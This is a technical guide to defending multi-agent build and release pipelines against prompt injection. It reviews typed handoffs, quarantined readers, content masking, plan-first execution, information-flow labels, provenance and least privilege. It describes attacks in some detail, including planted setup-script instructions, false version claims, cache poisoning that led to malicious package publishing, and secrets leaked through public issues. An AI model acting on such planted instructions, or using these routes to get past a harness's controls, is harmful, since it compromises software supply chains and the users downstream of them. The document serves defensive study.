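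| Instruction files and skills | A script or package writes or changes them | The harness loads them as instructions |
| Agent settings and environment variables | A script leaves a settings file in the project | The harness reads it at the start, before the model sees anything |
| Version-control hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain moments) | A script adds one | It runs when the release agent records a change |
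| Installed packages and the list of exact versions | The research agent installs a package to test it | The build includes the package or runs its code |
| Build and download caches | A script replaces saved files | The build restores them |
| The machine itself | A script leaves a process running or replaces a common program | The release agent's commands run alongside it or call it |
| Agent memory, saved goals and scheduled tasks | The research agent saves a planted claim or step | The harness later puts it into the release agent's prompt |
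| Issues, comments and branches on GitHub | The research agent posts there, or a stranger does | The release agent reads them while preparing the release |
| Web addresses and movable version names | The attacker changes what they point to after a check | The release agent downloads the new contents |

A check on the brief covers the first row and can at best flag the addresses in the last. A research agent without a shell or file-writing tools has far fewer ways to leave something behind, provided that its skills cannot run scripts either. Giving each agent its own machine and its own copy of the project would remove most of the channels in the rows between, but the release agent could still read a comment that the research agent left on a GitHub issue.

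## Restricting the handoff to fixed fields and choices

Giving each agent its own machine closes most of the side channels, but the research agent still has to send its brief to the release agent. The team can't rely on the release agent to ignore a command planted in the brief, but it can keep the command from reaching that agent, which works however persuasive the wording is.

The team replaces the brief's free prose with answers that can't contain an instruction, such as yes or no. The research agent can still read anything, but ordinary software passes on only answers of the expected kind.

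### From two models to typed fields

Willison (2023) proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

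The controller lets the privileged model refer to text by name without seeing it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model outputs a command to summarize $VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs a command to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller displays the summary.

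A release agent could set the recommended version of the networking library in the same way, without seeing the number. But it could not base a decision on a value it can't see, such as whether the upgrade requires changes to the team's own code. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The privileged model may see the answer if software confirms that it is exactly one of those categories.

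Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is hard to build and awkward to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. He later credited CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, with addressing a flaw in his solution.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a general rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output should not manipulate later agents either, which rules out a free-prose brief.

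The paper describes six designs that follow the rule to some degree. In *map-reduce*, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether a file contains an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the answers about other files. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the plan is to email today's schedule to the user's boss, text planted in the calendar can change the body of the email but can't add another tool call.

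One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies is a coding agent that reads outside documentation, much like the pipeline in the running example. In the safest version, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of the library's functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The coding agent loses all explanations and examples. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an injection unlikely to survive the conversion, but it remains possible. An instruction could still pass as a function name, since "run_setup_script_first" would be valid and is only 22 characters long.

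*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) closes this gap by banning free text from the handoff. The quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. It may return only a few values at once, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. An agent that fixes bugs from GitHub issues would receive the file, the line number and the type of bug instead of the issue itself. The file has to be a choice from the project's own list, or its name would be free text again. Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in their three case studies, on online shopping, calendar scheduling and bug fixing.

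### The quarantined reader in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly strict version. L3M is a harness from Amazon written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, but it never opens a report itself.

1. The agent calls a small program.
2. The program fetches the report and starts a fresh model with no permissions. This model, the *quarantined reader*, has no project files, no network access and none of the agent's authority.
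3. The program gives the reader the report and one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in the parser (the part of a program that interprets its input).
4. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply counts as "unclear", as does a failure or a timeout.
5. The agent receives that one word, and the harness discards the reader.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attack on the reader succeeds. A report containing instructions to push code to the project's main branch may take over the reader completely, but the reader cannot push anything. It can only influence which of three words the agent receives, and the team chose those words before anyone opened the report.

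The paper's experiments measure how much coding work agents complete with restricted tools. None tests the quarantined reader against an attack, so the case for it rests on the design.

### How much a page can influence the agent

The design sets a measurable limit on the attacker's influence. A *bit* is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a reader can return N different answers, each call passes on at most log₂ N bits. With three answers, the limit is about 1.58 bits.

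Over k calls there are Nᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the limit is k × log₂ N bits. Twenty calls with three possible answers each can pass on at most about 32 bits. The limit holds even if the agent chooses each question based on the previous answers, because there are still only 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

The same arithmetic gives a much higher limit for prose. Plain English text uses about 95 characters, including punctuation, so each character can carry up to 6.6 bits, and a 2,000-character brief can carry about 13,000 bits. An instruction such as "Run this script before upgrading" takes up only 32 characters.

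Eisenach and colleagues also require that the timing and failures of a call reveal nothing beyond the word itself. If the agent could also see whether the reader answered quickly or slowly, each call would have six possible outcomes instead of three, and the limit would rise to about 2.58 bits. Converting every failure to "unclear" keeps a crash from adding a fourth outcome.

The limit measures influence, not harm. Thirty-two bits can encode four ordinary characters, but the release agent has no reason to decode them. But a single bit can do serious damage if the release agent publishes a product whenever the answer is "yes".

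### The brief as three fields

In the running example, the team could replace the brief with three fields:

- **Version:** one entry from the package registry's own list of versions
- **Breaking changes:** yes or no
- **Severity of the security hole it fixes:** none, low, high or critical

The harness fetches the list of versions directly from the registry, checks each field and discards everything else that the research agent wrote. If the list has 40 versions, there are 40 × 2 × 4 = 320 possible briefs, so each brief can carry at most about 8.3 bits of information.

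Many registries allow words in version names, for example to mark test releases, so whoever publishes the library could put a short message in the version field. The harness can prevent this by accepting only version names made of digits and full stops.

| What the research agent found | Free-prose brief | Three fields |
|---|---|---|
| A planted line about running a setup script | Arrives as an upgrade step | No field can hold it |
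| A version that doesn't exist | Arrives as a recommendation | The harness rejects it |
| A false claim that 3.1 is the patched version | Arrives as a recommendation | Arrives as "3.1" |
| A warning that the claim comes from one forum comment | Arrives, if the research agent includes it | Lost |
| Instructions for adapting the team's code | Arrive in full | Arrive as "breaking changes: yes" |

The fixed fields stop the planted command whatever model the team uses, which a system prompt can't guarantee. They don't stop the planted false fact, because the attacker needs only one bit to change the choice between 3.1 and 3.2, and the fields leave eight available.

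The fields also leave the release agent with less to do. If there are no breaking changes, an ordinary script could set the version number, run the tests and publish the product.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

When an agent has to use a website, most of the pages mix the owner's text with text from strangers. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide only the strangers' text from the agent. On GitLab, a code-hosting site similar to GitHub, the agent sees the menus and buttons but a labelled placeholder instead of each issue description.

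To learn about a hidden region, the agent sends a question to a quarantined reader and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be true or false, a number within a stated range, a date, or one of up to ten options. The agent can ask about each region at most five times per task, which makes it hard to extract hidden text letter by letter.

The researchers tested the design with WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in web pages. WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them, for instance by giving the agent a task that required reading the issue containing the planted instructions.

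| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Defensive prompt | 8% |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with the issue description wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

These figures are weak evidence on their own because they cover only 12 attacker goals and one older model (Claude Sonnet 4), with margins of up to eight percentage points. The design itself is stronger evidence, since a placeholder contains no instruction to follow. That argument holds only if every untrusted region is labeled correctly, and the last row shows the effect of one mistake.

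Nikolić and colleagues expect site owners to supply the labels, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough. They also had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all text removed so that planted text could not mislead it. The model found every untrusted group of elements on Reddit but missed about a tenth of those on GitLab.

On ten purpose-built websites, three newer models completed about as many tasks with masking as without, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On the real GitLab software, they still solved most of the 41 kinds of task with masking, but gave up on four that needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address.

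### Writing the plan before reading anything

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a system in which the agent plans the whole task before it sees any content from the site. A model writes a program based on the user's request and a catalogue of the site's operations, such as searching for a product or posting a comment. The model tests the program on simulated responses, and a separate process then runs it on the live site.

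Text from the site can fill in the program's variables or determine which of its branches runs, but it can't add an operation. If the program fails, the model can revise it up to three times. It receives only error messages that the catalogue's own code generates, because a message that quoted a web page could carry planted text back to the model.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ordinary agents that choose each step after looking at the site. One used a browser, and the other could also use Baya's catalogue. The tests covered 581 ordinary tasks on four sites and 84 planted attacks on two. The table shows the average result from three models in each test.

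| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% |
| Browser and catalogue | 66.7% | 16.2% |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% |

The last column counts all attacks that moved the agent towards the attacker's goal, including those that never reached it. Attacks on the ordinary agents reached their goal in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, and there only 5.6% of the time. Baya's advantage in preventing harm was therefore much smaller in this test than its advantage in that column.

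Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. The catalogue explains only part of this, because one of the ordinary agents had it too. Chow and colleagues suggest that writing one complete program suits current models better than choosing between clicks and catalogue operations at every step. But on a shop's administration site, the ordinary agent with the catalogue beat Baya with two of the three models. During the attack tests on a forum, Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.1% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary agent with the catalogue.

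Chow and colleagues also ran the masking system on 154 GitLab tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It completed 75.3% of them, compared with 92.9% for Baya and 64.9% for the ordinary browser agent, although the masking system was allowed up to 120 steps per task and the browser agent only 30. No planted attack influenced either defended system. But with this model on GitLab, none influenced the ordinary agents either, so the comparison provides little evidence about security.

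Baya took about five and a half minutes and $0.70 per task, compared with about a minute and a half and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the catalogue. Those figures don't include the researchers' work building each site's catalogue by hand.

The larger restriction is that the user's request must determine the possible steps in advance. In the running example, "find the patched version, adopt it, run the tests and publish" meets this condition, but "follow the upgrade notes" does not, because the notes contain the steps, including the planted setup script. An earlier analysis found that every task in the original version of the benchmark met the condition, but benchmark tasks tend to be well defined.

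### Wrong answers in the right form

An attacker who takes over a quarantined reader can still make it return an allowed answer that is wrong. As Eisenach and colleagues put it, "a wrong no is still wrong." Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against, and Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change a task's outcome without adding steps.

To find out what damage wrong answers could do on GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues had a model play an attacker who could dictate every answer, as long as it was of the right type. Most of the attacks it found only wasted the agent's time, but two threatened security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the reader whether each project in turn is "dotfiles" and acts on the first "true". If the attacker's project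 comes first and the reader wrongly returns "true", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

The researchers suggest asking about every candidate before acting and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. A release agent could use the same precaution. If it asks whether each version closes the security hole and gets a "yes" for both 3.1 and 3.2, it should stop and ask a person.

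Using a separate reader for each page, as in map-reduce, also helps, because an attacker would have to control a large share of the pages to change the majority answer. That is hard for a popular product with hundreds of reviews, but much easier for a library that few people write about.

### Work that needs prose

Suppose version 3.2 renames a function that the team's product uses. From "Breaking changes: yes", the release agent learns that the code needs work, but not what to change. The team could add fields for the old and new names, and an ordinary program could build the lists of allowed names from the library's source code, with limits on what a name may contain. These fields don't help if the function keeps its name but behaves differently, because someone has to explain the difference.

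Nikolić and colleagues handle such cases by asking the user. When the agent declares a task unsolvable, the reader may propose a free-text answer. The user sees this answer next to the question and the original content, and can approve, edit or reject it. With this option, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking.

The safety of this option depends on the user's judgement. Users can easily check a contributor's name, but a planted upgrade step looks much like a real one. Willison doubted that approvals would work at all, since people who see many requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Approvals are more likely to work if the agent rarely asks for them, and only four of the 41 kinds of GitLab task needed approval.

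The fields no longer protect the release agent if it can open the changelog when it needs more detail, although allowing this would be easier. Eisenach and colleagues give the same warning about their reader, because an agent that also fetches the page still reads the planted instruction. Text can also bypass the fields through a shared workspace, as it did in Meged's attack on OpenAI's issue-sorting workflow.

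Even a release agent with its own machine and no web access may read text written by strangers. When it builds the product, the networking library can print warnings written by the library's developers. A warning containing an instruction to run a setup script would reach the agent as a tool result, with no research agent involved. To prevent this, the harness would have to restrict build output as Baya restricts error messages, for example by passing on only whether the build succeeded and which of the team's own files failed.

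## Tracking where data came from and what real verification requires

Fixed fields keep planted commands away from the release agent, but they also remove explanations it may need. The harness can instead let the text through, *label* it as possibly written by a stranger, and block any sensitive action the text could have influenced. The harness stores the label separately from the text, so nothing an attacker writes on a web page can change it.

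### Integrity labels

Kenneth Biba published the standard model of integrity labels in 1977. It ranks data and programs by integrity. In its strict form, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. Under this rule, a research agent would have to rank no higher than the forum pages it reads. In a looser variant called *low-water mark*, a program may read lower-ranked data, but its own level then drops to match.

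Systems for agents mostly follow the looser variant. With two levels, where untrusted ranks below trusted, the rules are:

1. The harness labels each item when it enters the system.
2. Anything derived from several items takes the lowest of their labels: I(output) = min(I(input₁), …, I(inputₙ)).
3. A high-integrity action, such as publishing, may go ahead only if everything that could have influenced it is trusted.

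In the running example, the team's request is trusted and the forum page is untrusted. The brief derives from both, so its label is min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted. The label stays the same even if the brief describes its findings as verified. Once the release agent reads the brief, everything it produces is also untrusted, so the harness blocks publication.

This works only if the handoff preserves the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these rules to agents. FIDES treats system and user messages as trusted unless the developer chooses another label. The harness in the running example delivers the brief as a user message, so by default a forum user's claim would arrive as trusted. The team would have to carry the brief's label over explicitly.

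A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written an item. A derived item gets the combined lists of its sources, so a brief based on the maintainers' release notes and a public forum would include "anyone" among its possible writers.

### How FIDES enforces the rules

FIDES runs in the harness. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that breaks it. An attacker who completely fools the model still can't change the labels.

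With these rules alone, the first web page would block every later action. FIDES therefore puts the parts of an untrusted result that would lower the model's level into variables, as in Willison's two-model design, and shows the model only the variables' names. In a reply from the package registry, for example, the upload date could stay visible while the uploader's description went into a variable. A quarantined reader can answer questions about the hidden text.

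FIDES labels a tool call separately from its arguments. Suppose the team asks the release agent to find the patched version and install it. The agent can decide to call the installer without reading any web text, so the call is trusted. But the version number comes from a variable and is untrusted. A policy has to check the version number as well as the call to stop the agent from installing 3.1.

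Costa and colleagues say the policies in their tests did not check arguments, so their results are weak evidence of how FIDES would handle a false version number. Still, *information-flow* systems, the family FIDES belongs to, are well suited to the problem in principle. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that covers several of them, concludes that untrusted influence can make an action unsafe even if the content looks harmless, as "Version 3.1 is the patched one" does.

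### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies allowed.

The checks had a high cost in completed tasks. The table gives completion rates without attacks.

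| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better. But better models can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent.

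The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A team labelling its own tools doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target.

### CaMeL and the attacks that labels actually stop

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks labels through a program instead of a conversation. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model turns the user's request into code in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside text. A custom interpreter then runs the code and records which values each variable came from.

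Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. In Willison's earlier design, an attacker who took over the quarantined model could return a different address, and the controller would use it. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a policy can allow sending only to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other. The same risk and the same safeguard apply to the version number in the running example.

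*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning the policies on reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with the policies on, but only 5 out of 622 succeeded with them off.

The policies made little difference to security because most of the attacks were easy to stop without them. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the plan for the task would never contain. For instance, a program written to summarize recent transactions has no command for sending money. Fixing the plan in advance defeats these attacks without any labels. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contained steps the attacker could use. The same is true of a release agent whose plan is to install a version and publish,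 so a high overall score on AgentDojo may overstate how well the agent is protected.

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks labels. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. An install command built by adding an untrusted "3.1" to a standard phrase could therefore lose its untrusted label.

Another mistake concerns steps that a program skips. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if a web page reports a problem. If the page reports nothing, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the original label on "approved". Yet whoever wrote the page has determined the answer by leaving the problem out. (The example in the paper leaks a secret instead, but the same gap would affect integrity.)

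Garby and colleagues avoided such mistakes in their own system by proving its rules correct in Lean. Their proof covers the interpreter that calls the model, but a team still has to label its data sources correctly.

### Why nearly everything becomes untrusted

A language model combines everything in its context when it writes, so the harness can't easily determine which items affected a particular sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. After the research agent reads one forum comment, even a version number it copied correctly from the registry is untrusted. Once the release agent reads the brief, all of its commands become untrusted too, including those unrelated to the library.

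Researchers call this *label creep*. Rules for protecting secrets had the same problem in reverse. Under Clark Weissman's 1969 *high-water mark* rule, an ordinary dictionary became confidential once someone opened it while writing a confidential document, and over time everything drifted towards the highest level of secrecy.

More precise tracking can reduce the creep. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is designed to determine whether untrusted data actually influenced an action. In 140 test cases without such influence, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 other cases, untrusted data influenced which action the agent chose without appearing in the action itself. FIDES missed 23 of these and NeuroTaint missed three.

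NeuroTaint's own developers ran the comparison, but their tool did worse than FIDES on harmless cases involving several sources or overlapping topics. It raised a false alarm in all 14 cases, compared with nine for FIDES. Research on a single library would produce many topic overlaps, because most of the pages discuss the same few versions.

*Sightline* (2026) describes another way to estimate which inputs an output draws on, so that the harness can drop the other inputs' labels. In its AgentDojo tests, a policy like FIDES's still blocked all 34 attack calls. However, the labels now depend partly on an estimate. Sightline kept the necessary labels in almost all of the attack cases, but an attacker who understood the method might look for cases where it drops them.

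### Labels inferred from the structure of a web page

Someone has to supply the first label, which is difficult when a web page mixes text from several people. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) has a model infer the labels and uses Biba's rules to limit the effect of the model's mistakes.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. To label an element, Prismata shows the model only that element and the ones that contain it, not what is inside or beside it. This follows the rule against reading down. A heading such as "Customer Reviews" can therefore mark a section as untrusted before the model sees any reviews. The rule against writing up prevents an element from getting a higher label than the one that contains it.

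A separate check determines whether the user's task requires each button or link. Prismata removes untrusted text that the task doesn't need. If the task does need the text, the agent can read it but can't click anything inside it.

In tests on simulated websites, Prismata reduced average attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a small drop, though the agent was not very capable to begin with. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, about 0.1% of the paths through the page exposed the labelling model to untrusted text with no earlier warning.

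Villa and colleagues don't try to stop fake reviews if the user's task requires reading reviews. The forum comment about version 3.1 is similar. The research agent has to read forum posts to do its job, so Prismata would mark the comment as user content and let the agent read it.

### Whether ordinary harnesses use labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Developers have to turn it on and label their data sources. If they forget to label a tool, its results count as trusted. Once the agent has read an untrusted GitHub issue, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the context.

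Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a widely used coding agent. So far, the setting covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. As of October 2026, no widely used coding harness appears to enforce integrity labels by default.

GitHub's server also marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If the research agent saved a poisoned changelog in the team's private repository, the release agent would read it back as trusted, even if the harness had tracked its untrusted label perfectly until then.

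### Raising a label

If trust labels could only fall, the release agent could never act on anything the research agent learned from the web. *Endorsement* is an explicit decision, under a stated rule, to raise a piece of data's trust level.

FIDES can decide whether to accept an untrusted answer based on the answer's type. An untrusted yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may accept it where it would refuse free text. Garby and colleagues' language instead has an *endorse* command that a reviewer can find in the program. In one of their examples, an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories, endorses the category and uses it as the subject of a reply.

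Endorsement recovered much of the lost work. Garby and colleagues' agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate with policies enabled. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing the endorse command reduced completion from 75% to 62.5%.

Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both in the same way. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's program endorsed the contents, and the agent paid the attacker. When endorsement was unavailable, the harness blocked the payment.

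Garby and colleagues consider this attack out of scope for information-flow defences, because the user had asked the agent to rely on the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes the same case. The false version number works the same way. If the release agent's program takes the version from the brief, endorses it and publishes, the labels offer no further protection.

The rule for endorsing therefore has to test whatever might be wrong. A rule that accepts any version in the registry's list would accept 3.1, which is a real version. It checks that the version is listed but doesn't test the claim about the security hole.

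### What each check proves

The harness can fetch the fact again by downloading the maintainers' security advisory and reading the patched version from a fixed field. If the advisory lists 3.2, a brief recommending 3.1 fails. A pass proves only that the advisory named the same version when the harness downloaded it. The maintainers could still have been wrong, or someone could have broken into their account.

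The team has to choose the advisory's address in advance. If the address came from the brief, the attacker could supply a page that agreed with the false claim. The harness could also discard the brief's number and use the one from the advisory. It would then not need to endorse the brief, because the number would come from a source with its own, higher label.

**Comparing a hash or signature.** The harness can compare the downloaded library's hash with the one in the registry. A match proves that the file is the one the registry lists as version 3.1. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed that exact file. Neither check would catch the false claim, because 3.1 is a genuine release with a security hole.

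These checks still help against a poisoned cache if the hash covers the file the build will use. Cline's cache check hashed the list of library versions instead, so it couldn't detect altered cache contents.

**Building and testing in a clean environment.** The harness can start a new machine with no files from the research agent, build the product with the recommended version and run the tests. If they pass, the product builds there and behaves correctly in the situations the tests cover. Version 3.1 would probably pass, since a security hole rarely stops a program from working normally. The check would catch the false claim only if the tests included an attempt to exploit the hole.

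A human approval proves that someone with access to the approver's account accepted what was on the screen. If the screen shows only the brief, the approver has no more evidence than the release agent. An approver who checks the brief against the maintainers' advisory could catch the mistake, but a program can make the same comparison every time. The team should save approval requests for questions that a program can't settle.

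The table compares the checks on the false claim and two other attacks.

| Check | "Version 3.1 is the patched one" | Altered library file in a shared cache | Setup script added to the upgrade steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the advisory again | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the advisory also lists the upgrade steps |
| Compare the library's hash | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
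| Build and test on a clean machine | Misses it, unless a test exploits the hole | Avoids it, if the machine doesn't restore the cache | May reveal it, if the script runs there without credentials |
| Ask a person | Depends on whether they consult the advisory | Probably misses it | Depends on whether they recognise the script as suspicious |

Only the first check compares the version number with independent evidence about the security hole. The other three can protect the release from different attacks, but passing them would not make the claim about 3.1 any more likely to be true.

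### Signed outputs and delegation records

An attestation can show that the brief came unchanged from the research agent's harness, but not that its findings are true. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) adds a record of who delegated the work.

In Liu and Yu's design, the service that runs an agent, called the *deployer*, signs a hash of each output the agent releases. The agent never holds the signing key, so a planted instruction can't make it sign something else directly. But the deployer signs whatever the agent produces, including output determined by an attacker. The signature shows only that the agent released the output. Liu and Yu state that their system does not prevent prompt injection or check whether an output is safe.

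The second part is for jobs that pass between organisations. Suppose an attacker steals one deployer's key and uses it to claim that another deployer delegated a job to that one. In two of the designs that Liu and Yu compared, only the deployer receiving the job has to sign the delegation record, so the false claim passes. In the third, both deployers have to sign, so the check rejects the claim. An attacker with both keys would still succeed.

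In a test with 30 tasks on a single computer, signing and checking raised the average time per task only slightly, from about 771 to 813 milliseconds. Liu and Yu recommend the simpler single-signature design when all the agents belong to one organisation, which would cover the team in the running example.

These records are mainly useful after an incident. If version 3.1 turned out to be vulnerable, the team could find the brief that recommended it and look for other briefs from the same source. The signed record could also carry the brief's integrity label, which would prevent anyone from changing the label between the two harnesses.

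### Malicious packages with valid provenance

*Build provenance* is an attestation of how a package was built. It identifies the source repository, the build service and the build job. Two attacks in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid provenance.

On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, describes the attack in three steps:

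1. The attacker submitted a pull request, and a misconfigured job ran its code with access to the main repository's cache.
2. The code poisoned the cache, which the release job later restored.
3. Inside the release job, the attacker's code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The token also let the attacker obtain valid attestations, which correctly listed the repository, job and main branch. Something similar could have happened at Cline if someone had poisoned the cache of a release job that issued attestations.

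At level 2 of the SLSA standard, which npm's built-in provenance reaches, a hosted service builds the package and authenticates the provenance record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't poison another's cache or reach the key that signs the records. Some reports had said the malicious packages met level 3, but SLSA found that the build service did not meet that level's requirements. SLSA argues that a level 3 service would have prevented the cache poisoning.

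Even level 3 would not show that the source code was safe. On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages, according to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks. The packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The attacker pushed code to Red Hat's repositories without review and started jobs that built and published it. The provenance was valid because Red Hat's own build system had produced the packages.

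BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that every supply-chain trust check passed. The attacker worked on temporary branches and never touched the protected main branch. If the provenance recorded the branch, a user who accepted only packages built from main could have rejected the attacker's packages. That rule would not have stopped the TanStack packages, whose provenance correctly named main.

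At TanStack, the release job's tests failed in both runs that published malicious packages, but only after the attacker's code had published them. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the attack by hours. An independent party could also rebuild each package from the same source on a separate machine. Where builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, a poisoned package would differ from the rebuilt copy.

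Provenance protects against an impostor who publishes a package from another repository. It would not help with the false version number in the running example, because the maintainers did build and publish version 3.1.

An attestation can also record the result of a real check. SLSA describes a signed summary in which a trusted verifier states that a package met a particular policy. The team's harness could sign a similar statement after it finds version 3.2 in the maintainers' advisory, and the publishing step could refuse any release without one. The signing key would have to stay out of the release agent's reach, or an attacker who controlled that agent could sign the statement without doing the check.

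## Limiting what the release agent can do

The publishing token needs the same protection as the signing key. Some poisoned briefs will get past any check, so the team should assume that an attacker sometimes controls the release agent and work out what that attacker could reach.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs agents on repository chores. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company designed it expecting an agent to try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the intended ones. OpenAI likewise advises businesses that authorisation and policy controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

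### Least privilege for the release step

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. To move the product to a new version of the networking library, the release agent only needs to edit a few files and run the tests. A different program can do the publishing.

The harness can make the whole project read-only except for a short list of paths, such as the file that lists library versions and the folder with the product's source code. Build scripts, instruction files, version-control hooks and the definitions of automated jobs stay off the list. Listing the writable paths is safer than listing the protected ones, because any file nobody thought about is read-only. But an attacker who controls the agent can still put a back door in the source code, since the agent must be able to edit it.

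Leaving the token out of the prompt isn't enough to keep it from the agent. By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job runs in a single trust domain, where every process on the machine can see the secrets in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub warns that a hijacked agent with a shell can search those files, login keys, logs and Linux's records of running processes. Agentic Workflows therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps credentials in other containers. Even the language model's key is kept in a separate proxy that forwards the agent's requests.

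Without network access, the release agent can't download the planted setup script or send files to an attacker. It still needs the new version of the library, which the harness can download and check before the agent starts. If the agent needs the network for other reasons, a firewall can limit it to a list of permitted domains, as GitHub's does. Stolen data can still leave through a permitted domain if outsiders can read what the agent posts there. GitHub gives the example of secrets encoded in public issues and comments.

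A separate program, the *publisher*, holds the token and performs a short list of permitted operations. Here the only operation might be to publish a package file with a given hash under a given version number. The publisher can't run a setup script because it has no operation for that. It also shouldn't build the product, since a build runs code from the project and its libraries, and malicious code there could steal the token, as it did at TanStack.

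### Three dangerous properties

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker could use an agent to steal data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Agents in build pipelines often have all three. *GitInject* (2026) notes that they read issues and pull requests from strangers while holding a repository token, and can post comments for others to read.

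Willison's test is about theft, but an attacker who gets the team to ship version 3.1 of the library steals nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, also covers harmful actions. It lists three properties:

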